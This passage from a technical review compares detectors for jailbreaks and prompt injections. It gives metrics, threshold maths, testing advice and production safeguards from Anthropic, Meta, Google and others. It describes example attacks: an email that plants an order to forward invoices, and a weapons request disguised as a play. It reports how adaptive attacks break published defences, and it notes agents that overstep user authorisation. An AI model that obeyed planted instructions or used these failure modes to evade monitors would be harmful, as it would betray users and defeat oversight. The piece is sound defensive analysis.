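The user in case B makes a legitimate request, so the model should agree to help whether or not the email contains an attack. In the agreeing sentence, "this" could mean either summarising the email or forwarding the invoices. The most influential tokens may well be those of the user's own request, in which case soft removal would weaken that request and leave the planted instruction intact.

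Case C has the same problem, since the model should agree to compare hotels. In case D, the method could damage the answer. The user wants to know how long the cake needs in the oven, and weakening the one number that answers this would do more harm than weakening any other token in the recipe.

With a different target sentence, this jailbreak defence might detect prompt injection, though this is only a proposal. Suppose an assistant has read an email and is about to call its email tool. The program could compute the gradient of the log-probability of that call and use it to compare the influence of the user's request with that of the email. If nearly all the influence comes from the email, the call is suspicious. This check would raise a false alarm whenever a user tells the assistant to do what an email asks.

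### Injection detectors on a disguised request

Case A, in which a user asks for a nerve-agent recipe in the form of a play, has no separate data. An operator could still run known-answer detection by treating the whole message as data. The detection model then has to repeat a secret word and ignore the request for a play.

If the detection model writes the play or refuses to write it, its output lacks the word and the detector flags the message. Some harmful requests would therefore trigger the detector by accident. But a request for a love poem can also make the model omit the word, which fits DataSentinel's chance-level results on user prompts.

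The focus score needs an instruction as well as data. The deepset test by Hung and colleagues suggests that a dummy instruction can be enough for single messages, at least when the attacks try to displace an earlier instruction. A disguised harmful request doesn't have to do that, so a request for a play about a nerve agent could draw as much attention away from the dummy instruction as a request for a play about a wedding, and get the same score.

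AlignSentinel is more promising because it compares the user's message with the system prompt. In its direct-injection benchmark, Jia and colleagues put several constraints in the system prompt, then combined user prompts with constraints that agreed with or opposed those in the system prompt. Each agent has about 200 samples, 35% of which oppose the system prompt.

A developer could use the same arrangement for safety rules. If the system prompt forbids help with chemical weapons, the play conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, so to the detector the jailbreak is a direct prompt injection. The benchmark doesn't show whether this works when the user hides the conflict, because its constraints are explicit and a disguise is meant to keep the model from recognising that the rule applies.

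### A refusal test on injections

The closest direct cross-test is of SmoothLLM, which alters copies of a prompt and, like Gradient Cuff, searches the replies for refusal phrases. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) tested it on a set of jailbreaks, a general set of prompt injections and three sets of their own. They made these three by adding the same injected instruction to half the items in a collection of film reviews, open questions or text messages. The table gives SmoothLLM's AUROC.

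| Protected model | Jailbreaks | Injections | Film reviews | Open questions | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5, 3B | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, 32B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

SmoothLLM performs close to chance on the general injection set with all four models. The researchers had removed every attack that failed against the protected model, so a shortage of working attacks cannot explain the result.

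The last three columns seem to contradict this, probably because the planted order was to print a letter apologising for being unable to handle the request. If the attack succeeds, the reply is likely to contain "I'm sorry" or a similar phrase, which a search for refusal phrases would find. An order to forward invoices would not produce such a phrase. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this possible effect on their results, although they point out that refusal-phrase tests fail when the attacker's desired output doesn't match the list.

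The AUROCs also need some care, because several detectors in the comparison may produce only a yes-or-no decision. With one decision rule there is only one point on the ROC curve, and the area under the straight lines through it is

AUROC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

A detector that flags 70% of attacks and 20% of harmless prompts therefore gets 0.75. One that gives every prompt the same label gets 0.5, even if its underlying score could separate some attacks at a different threshold. SmoothLLM's refusal vote failed on these injections, but the results don't rule out a weak signal in its refusal rate.

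### Harm classifiers and injection detectors on both attacks

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a broader cross-test on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that each of four methods flagged. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B instructed to assess the prompt, and the activation probe is a linear classifier trained on several kinds of attack.

| Method | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Harmless prompts |
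|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Activation probe | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard flags nearly every harmful request in plain form but misses about 70% of jailbreaks and indirect injections. The injections it catches may mostly resemble case C, where the planted order is itself harmful. An injection detector from the security firm ProtectAI flagged none of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's test and only 8% of the indirect injections, and it raised false alarms on 4.2% of harmless prompts.

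The judge's 7.1% on injections depends heavily on its instructions. On a smaller set, the share of indirect injections it flagged ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions. The version that caught 93% would be unusable on an inbox because it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

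A judge can also detect prompt injection directly if it receives the user's request. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a tool result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false positive rate, the model caught 55% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 78% on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents. On BIPIA it caught only 8%.

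BIPIA includes injections that ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. These are close to case B, except that obeying them has less serious consequences. Liu found that the detector PIGuard caught 93% of them, but its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 39%, and none of the other methods caught more than 20%. Most detectors have little to recognise in these injections, which contain neither harmful content nor an open attempt to override the model's instructions.

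### Prompt Guard and merged labels

The first version of Prompt Guard, from 2024, is a small classifier that labels text as a prompt injection, a jailbreak or benign. Hung and colleagues counted both attack labels as prompt injection and added the two scores in their tests of Attention Tracker. Measured this way, Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on the deepset prompts.

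Adding the injection and jailbreak scores is reasonable for text from third parties, because a web page should contain neither attack. According to Liu, Meta's own score for indirect injection is also a sum. There is less reason to add the scores for a user's message. Users are entitled to give instructions, so a high injection score may come from a legitimate request and is less suspicious than a high jailbreak score.

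The two sums also differ in that Meta's score adds probabilities, while Hung and colleagues' appendix describes adding logits, the numbers a model computes before turning them into probabilities. If that description is literal, the two methods can rank texts differently, as these invented values show.

| Text | Benign logit | Injection logit | Jailbreak logit | Sum of attack logits | Probability of either attack |
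|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 77% |

Text 1 is almost certainly an injection, but its low jailbreak logit cancels the high injection logit, so the sum ranks it below text 2. If Hung and colleagues used logits, their test may have made Prompt Guard look worse than it is.

Merging also hides which attack a detector misses. Suppose a test contains 80 jailbreaks and 20 indirect injections, and the detector catches 76 of the jailbreaks and 2 of the injections. Its overall TPR is 78%, but the developer of an email assistant would care more about its 10% TPR on injections. An application also cannot tell from a merged score whether to refuse the user's message or to discard a document and carry on.

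Prompt Guard 2 resolves the ambiguity by narrowing its task. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which introduces it, the classifier looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques in user input or tool output, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. It is therefore likely to catch case B only if the email's author adds one of these techniques to the order about invoices.

Liu's results fit this description. At a false positive rate of 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69% of the AgentDojo attacks, which openly address the model and often tell it to ignore other instructions, but only 10% of the BIPIA attacks. The first version showed the opposite pattern, catching 10% of the AgentDojo attacks and 36% of the BIPIA attacks.

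Prompt Guard also relies on recognisable techniques to detect jailbreaks. In *SelfGrader*'s tests, Prompt Guard flagged every hand-written jailbreak but none of the harmful requests in Bengali, which contain no role-play or override for the classifier to detect.

Injection detectors are often trained on jailbreaks, so a test on jailbreaks may be easier for them than a test on planted instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests classifiers from ProtectAI and Meta, treats a set of role-play and jailbreak prompts as close to the classifiers' training data. A good score on such a set is weak evidence that a detector would flag an ordinary sentence planted in an email.

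### Techniques that work on both attacks

Some techniques are useful against both attacks because they do not depend on refusal. One is to change parts of the prompt and measure how the whole reply changes. UniGuardian first has the protected model reply to the original prompt. It then replaces different sets of words with a mask and recomputes the model's values for the tokens of that same reply. The score for masked copy i is

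S_i = (1/k) Σ_j (σ(L_ij) − σ(L_bj))²

where k is the number of tokens in the reply, L_ij is the model's output for token j after masking, L_bj is its output with the original prompt, and σ converts each value to a number between 0 and 1. The program expresses each S_i as a number of standard deviations above the average for that prompt, and the highest value becomes the suspicion score.

Suppose five masked copies have scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.20. Their average is 0.05 and their standard deviation is about 0.075, so the last score is 2.0 standard deviations above the average. If that copy's mask covers words in a planted instruction, the method has detected the attack and roughly located it.

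On the four models, UniGuardian had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 on the general injection set and 0.83 to 0.87 on the jailbreaks. SmoothLLM also changes the prompt and reruns the model, but its AUROCs on the same injections were 0.49 to 0.56. UniGuardian measures the whole reply, not just refusals, which probably accounts for much of the difference, though its continuous score also has an advantage over SmoothLLM's yes-or-no vote. UniGuardian wasn't the best method in every test, although Lin and colleagues say it was. On the smallest model, for example, SmoothLLM scored 0.86 on the film reviews and UniGuardian scored 0.80.

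UniGuardian is likely to struggle with case D. Masking the baking time in the recipe would greatly change the answer, and the score does not distinguish an attack from information the user wants. The UniGuardian paper acknowledges that masking essential words in a clean prompt can also change the reply. UniGuardian may also miss an attack made of many words that reinforce each other, such as a long role-play, because masking a few of them may have little effect.

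Long documents add two more problems. By default, a 50-word prompt gets 100 masked copies with three masked words each, while a 4,000-word document gets 8,000 copies with 12 masked words each. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of copies. If the scores of harmless text were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 copies and 3.8 for 8,000. A fixed threshold would therefore flag long documents more often, so an operator would need to adjust it for length.

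Classifiers can also learn to detect both attacks from a model's activations. Fomin's activation probe, the most balanced method in his comparison, uses the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. He tested it on datasets it had not seen in training, where its AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

The probe may partly have learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so the probe could often classify a prompt correctly from clues about its source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the same activations with 89% accuracy. The choice of model also matters, since a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks while one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. At a lower threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe also flagged 17% of ordinary business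 emails from the Enron collection, which is a high rate for an email assistant.

### Role confusion as a possible common cause

A model can recognise a planted order only if it keeps track of who wrote each part of the prompt. Applications use role tags to label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models instead infer the source largely from how the text sounds, so a planted order that sounds like a user can gain a user's authority.

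To measure this, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in each of five role tags in turn. They then trained a linear classifier, or role probe, to identify the tag from the model's activations. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For any token, the probe gives the probability of each role, and the researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness".

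They applied the probes to 200 real conversations with four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put the users' messages inside tool tags, Userness remained between 76% and 88%, although it should have fallen to nearly zero. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. Style affected the models' activations much more than the tags did.

Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. In 626 attempts at jailbreaks that imitate the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the probability of the reasoning role increased.

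The experiments on jailbreaks also support a causal explanation. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style reduced the average probability of the reasoning role from 79% to 29% and the jailbreak success rate from 61% to 10%. The researchers tried to preserve the meaning of the text, but rewriting could have changed its other properties.

Role confusion explains case B well, because the order to forward invoices sounds like something a user might write, but it explains only some jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues limit their argument to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role, and acknowledge that there are other kinds. A base64 encoding doesn't obviously imitate anyone, and neither does a request for a play about a nerve agent. Mismatched generalisation may explain these attacks better, because they can succeed even if the model correctly attributes the request to the user.

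Ye and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a text's tag and its apparent role might reveal an injection before the model replies. However, the user messages they placed in tool tags had high Userness even though they came from real conversations, not injection attacks. Ordinary emails and forum posts also sound like people talking, so a detector based on this mismatch alone could flag many of them. It would probably need a second check for whether the text tries to direct the assistant.

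### Which detector catches which case

The table combines test results with inferences from how the methods work. All entries for Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter on cases B, C and D are inferences. Case D is harmless, so flagging it is an error.

| Detector | Question asked | Inputs needed | Output | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Does the model refuse, or would it after a small shift? | Whole prompt, embeddings, sampled replies | Flag | A, but many fluent jailbreaks pass; C if the model tends to refuse; not B; passes D |
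| Token Highlighter | Which tokens most affect agreement to help? | Whole prompt, gradients | Reply to an altered prompt | Often stops A; unlikely to stop B; C uncertain; may damage the answer in D |
| Llama Guard | Is the content harmful? | Text | Label | A if the harm remains readable; C if the order is plainly harmful; not B; should pass D |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Does the text use an explicit jailbreak technique? | Text | Score | A, B and C if such a technique is present; should pass D |
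| Known-answer detection, DataSentinel | Does the data distract a model from repeating a word? | Data without the user's request | Flag | B and C; cannot reliably separate A from ordinary requests; may flag D |
| Attention Tracker | Does the data draw attention away from the instruction? | Marked request and data, attention weights | Score | B and C in short, simple data, but much less reliably in agents' tool results; A doubtful; D uncertain |
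| AlignSentinel | Does the text conflict with a higher-priority instruction? | Both texts with their positions, attention weights | One of three classes | B and C; possibly A if the system prompt forbids the request; should pass D |
| MELON | Would the agent take the same action without the user's request? | Marked request and data, a second run | Flag | B and C if they cause a tool call; not A; should pass D |
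| UniGuardian | Do a few words have an unusually large effect on the reply? | Whole prompt, the model's output values | Score and suspicious words | A, B and C if a few words are decisive; may flag D |
| Fomin's activation probe | Do the activations resemble those of known attacks? | Whole prompt, activations | Score | Some of A, B and C; D uncertain |

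## Setting thresholds, testing and placing a detector in a system

On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff had a TPR of 74.3% and an FPR of 3.4%. Suppose an operator gets the same rates on 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless requests. The detector would flag 743 of the attacks and 33,966 of the harmless requests, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

This percentage, the precision, depends on the share of requests that are attacks. If that share is π, then

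precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

TPR, FPR and AUROC do not depend on π, the share of requests that are attacks, so a detector can score well on all three even if most of its flags would be false when attacks are rare. At one attack per thousand requests, Gradient Cuff would need an FPR of about 0.074%, with the same TPR, for half of its flags to be correct. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, its true FPR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming an FPR of 0.074% would therefore take about 4,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, compared with the 100 that Hu and colleagues tested.

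AUROC can be especially misleading about how a detector performs at low false positive rates. On Meta's own English jailbreak benchmark, *LlamaFirewall* reports an AUROC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.98 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of the attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5%.

False alarms also add up over an agent's task. If an agent reads 20 tool results and the detector has an FPR of 1% on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming independent errors. Keeping that chance at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.05% per result. Real errors tend to cluster, because a detector that flags one page of a software manual will probably flag the next. Clustering lowers the share of tasks with a false alarm, but the detector may then interrupt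 nearly every task that involves a manual.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector tuned on one kind of text can fail on another, as Attention Tracker did on agents' tool results, so the harmless test data should come from the application. An operator can collect it in a shadow deployment, where the detector scores live traffic without acting on it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for a month with a new jailbreak detector.

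Thresholds for three earlier versions had been set to flag about 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, these versions flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%. The public data overestimated the flag rate in this case, but a detector can also flag more than expected on new traffic. In *SelfGrader*'s test, Gradient Cuff rejected half of the harmless coding tasks. Flagged traffic also includes real attacks, so the operator has to read a sample of it to estimate the false positive rate.

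Ordinary traffic contains few harmless requests that are hard to classify, so the operator should add some to the test set and report the results on them separately. A jailbreak detector could be tested on safety questions about household chemicals, and an injection detector on manuals and articles that quote prompt injections. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their classifiers flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others, although all had the same flag rate on WildChat.

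Attack results also need to be reported separately by type of attack and by the setting in which the agent works, because success rates can differ too widely for an average to be informative. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an injection success rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts, but 17.8% on the first attempt when the agent operates a graphical interface.

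The judge of whether an attack succeeded should be independent of the detector. If Llama Guard both filters replies and judges them, a harmful reply it misses passes the filter and then counts as safe. Cunningham and colleagues instead had a language model write a list of criteria for each forbidden question. They counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's reply.

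The timing of an alarm matters too. Meta tested LlamaFirewall on recordings of agents at work and counted an attack as prevented if a scanner flagged the recording at any point. An attack would therefore count as prevented even if the alarm came after the agent had sent the stolen data.

Automatic judges make mistakes, so people should check some of their decisions. Anthropic reviewed successful attacks by hand when it tested its browser agent (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). This removes attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successes. Finding successful attacks that the judge missed would also require reading a sample of those it counted as failures.

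The test set should be new to the detector's developers, and they should replace it once it becomes too easy. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that an attack success rate of 1% for a browser agent was still a "meaningful risk". It later retired its original browser test because no attack succeeded against its newest models. On a harder replacement, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. (The new figure counts only attacks that the model encountered, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.)

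Testing on unseen attacks can also show whether a fix works beyond the examples that prompted it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

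### Attackers who can try again

A single attack success rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. The Decoder reports a test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others, so a tester can't calculate the risk from 100 attempts from the success rate for one.

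Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test. This figure, too, is meaningful only because the number of attempts is known.

An adaptive test should specify the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts, the time or computation available, what the attacker knows about the detector and what feedback the detector gives. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to search for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The table shows how many methods worked on more than five of the eight questions. The researchers call these methods high-risk vulnerabilities.

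| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but too few vulnerabilities were found to show that it is more robust than the two-stage system. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is moderate evidence that they are better than the earlier design. The payments and questions also changed between tests.

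No participant found a method that got all eight answers from the two-stage system at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the payment programme found such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort. A system that withstands one group of attackers may therefore still fail against a better-equipped group.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections and fully or substantially broke all of them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 included Prompt Guard, PIGuard, DataSentinel and MELON, but not Gradient Cuff or Token Highlighter. However, adaptive attacks in Hu and colleagues' own tests had already halved Gradient Cuff's refusal rate in one case.

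Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. OpenAI says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it aims to keep increasing the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, and call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence.

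Detection can also help monitor accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts. At Gradient Cuff's rates on Vicuna, a detector would flag about 37 of 50 jailbreak attempts from one account, compared with about two of an ordinary user's 50 requests. A single flag is weak evidence, but 37 make the account stand out clearly. A crime writer's account might stand out too, so someone should read the requests before closing an account.

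This argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for indirect injections. A jailbreaker usually has to try prompts on the operator's own system, where failed attempts leave a record. Someone planting an injection in an email can test it on their own copy of the assistant, or on a similar product, and send only the version that works. The victim's account may then show no earlier failures.

### Where to put a detector and how to respond

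An operator can check text at four points. Each check is suited to different attacks and allows different responses.

| Point | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Jailbreaks, direct injections | Requests whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply | Refuse, log |
| Tool result | Indirect injections | Planted text that looks like ordinary content | Remove the text, warn the agent, log |
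| Model's output | Jailbreaks that passed the first check | Harmful actions with harmless wording | Stop the reply, log |
| Proposed action | Injections that deceived the agent | False summaries and other harm without an action | Block, let the agent try again, ask the user |

An agent can continue its task after a detector flags a likely injection in a tool result. In LlamaFirewall's example of a travel agent, the program drops the suspicious page and the agent continues without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the text but adds a warning, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A warning makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the agent can still use a harmless manual that was flagged, but it relies on the agent to heed it.

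Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Google's browser agent for Chrome checks pages for injections while the main model plans its next step. This saves time because the check only has to finish before the agent acts. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly.

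Developers disagree about how much a check on actions should read. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to check the agent's reasoning and actions for a point where the goal changes. Claude Code's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that a mistaken agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain injections.

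In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching harmful actions the agent had taken on its own initiative. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Because its input is restricted, the classifier can't determine where the account number on an invoice came from. If a thief has changed the number, the payment still appears to match the user's request. In case B, the input is enough to reveal a mismatch, because the user asked for a summary and the agent is about to send invoices to a stranger.

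The response to an alarm also has to suit the false alarm rate. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 reviewed actions is about 33%. This would be a serious problem if every alarm ended the session, but the agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer method. It stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

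Asking the user to approve every action may not be safer than using a classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected it about 5% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

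The study took place in an artificial environment where testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Still, Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests in real sessions, and the decline over time suggests that people stop reading the requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they may pay more attention to a few questions about important decisions than to a question about every command.

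### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even if a detector misses an injection, other measures can limit the damage. The simplest is to mark untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft developed one such method, spotlighting, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. It needs little computation, but it was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

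A stronger approach is to separate control from data, so that untrusted text can't determine the agent's actions. Willison's *Prompt injection* describes two such designs, his own Dual LLM pattern and Google DeepMind's CaMeL. In the Dual LLM pattern, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools. For case B, the plan would be to fetch the emails, have the second model summarise them and show the user the result, and the order to forward invoices couldn't add a step to that plan.

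The planted text could still make the summary false, since the second model reads it. Separation is also difficult when the user wants the data to determine the action. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her email", the program can't decide the whole plan before reading it.

Restricting an agent's permissions works even if the agent is completely deceived. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can use the three together to steal data. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft. For example, an assistant that can read invoices but can't send messages or open web addresses has no way to send the invoices to an attacker.

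Browser agents need some of these abilities to be useful, so their developers restrict them by task or by site. Parker describes a design for Chrome that keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The components that decide which sites are relevant don't read untrusted pages. Google launched with a simpler version that had only the second list. A fixed rule also limits the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, because an address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

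OpenAI recommends that users of its Atlas browser keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them. Fortune (2025) also describes a "Watch Mode" that keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Both Atlas and Chrome ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases. In case B, a confirmation message that names the recipient and the attached invoices would give the user a good chance of stopping the theft.

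These measures do little against a jailbreak by the user. In case A, all the text comes from the user, so there is no untrusted document to mark or keep away from the planning model. The harm is in the reply, so removing the model's access to email wouldn't prevent it. A confirmation request would go to the attacker, who would approve it.

Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the harm it does to other people if it is jailbroken. Without permission to send messages, for example, it can't send threats, whoever gave the order. But permissions don't stop a model from giving harmful information in its answers, so there the operator has to rely on the model's training, on detection, or on restricting who may use the model. An imperfect jailbreak detector may therefore be worth more than an equally imperfect injection detector in a well-restricted agent.

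### Jailbreak safeguards in production

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replies that provide it. The training data are synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about harmful and harmless content. The earlier design used one classifier for prompts and another for replies alone. A reply can look harmless without its prompt, so the newer exchange classifier evaluates both together while the model is still generating the reply.

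Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore added a cheaper first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the second. If the stages cost c_1 and c_2 per exchange and the first passes on a share p, the average cost is

C = c_1 + p · c_2

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so C was about 0.43 · c_2. The final system replaced the first classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which uses almost no compute, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. That lowers C to about 0.055 · c_2, an eighth as much, which agrees with the reduction the researchers report.

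Gradient Cuff could use the same arrangement. If it ran on only 5.5% of prompts, its 110 queries per run would average about six per prompt across all prompts. But it could catch only the jailbreaks that the first stage had flagged, so the first stage would need a very high TPR.

The probe gives every token a score based on the activations from all layers, then averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't cause an alarm. Training it is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training loss therefore gives position t the weight

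w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. Training concentrates on the most suspicious position, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless. When the probe passes an exchange to the second stage, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

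In the month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The published rate for the first Constitutional Classifiers was 0.38%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design with a new threshold, it flagged 0.073%. Most of the reduction in refusals therefore didn't require the new architecture.

The saving in computation is clearer. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt version. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the rebuilt version adds about the same amount, the final system adds less than 1%.

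These figures are for detecting content about weapons of mass destruction. Most traffic has nothing to do with that subject, so a low flag rate is easier to achieve than for a detector that covers everything a model should refuse.

### Injection safeguards in production

Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products and has open-sourced it. It combines Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck. Meta tested them on AgentDojo recordings from ten models.

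| Safeguard | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

If the two detectors missed attacks independently, the combination would let through about 1.2%, so their misses overlap only slightly. False alarms stop about one in ten of the tasks the agents would otherwise complete, a loss of usefulness that Meta calls modest. Prompt Guard 2 takes 19 or 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens, depending on its size, while AlignmentCheck is much slower because it uses a large model to reason about the agent's behaviour.

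The recordings contain only one style of attack, which openly presents the planted text as important instructions. Prompt Guard 2 is well suited to detecting this style, but *LlamaFirewall* warns that the classifier may not be enough against more varied attacks. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so the attackers could not respond to the detector.

Claude Code's action classifier also has two stages. The first makes a quick, deliberately cautious yes-or-no decision, and the second reasons about anything the first blocks. Anthropic reports the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks and the share of dangerous actions it misses.

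| | Harmless actions blocked | Synthetic data thefts missed | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

Here "overeager" means the agent exceeded what its user had authorised, with no attacker involved. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The data theft test is closer to a test of injection because it concerns the action an attacker would want, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

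Neither Parker's account of Chrome nor OpenAI's post on Atlas gives error rates for its safeguards. Microsoft (2025) describes similar layers for its products, including Spotlighting, the Prompt Shields detector, user consent and fixed rules that block known methods of stealing data. Prompt Shields covers both direct and indirect attacks. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to design their systems to contain them.

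Anthropic's newer browser test helps separate the effect of detection from that of the model. Without safeguards, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time, and the November 2025 probes lowered this only to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 5, the rate without safeguards was 3.8%. With newer probes and the action classifier, the rate fell to zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5. Most of the drop between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 came from improvements to the model, although the new safeguards stopped the remaining attacks.

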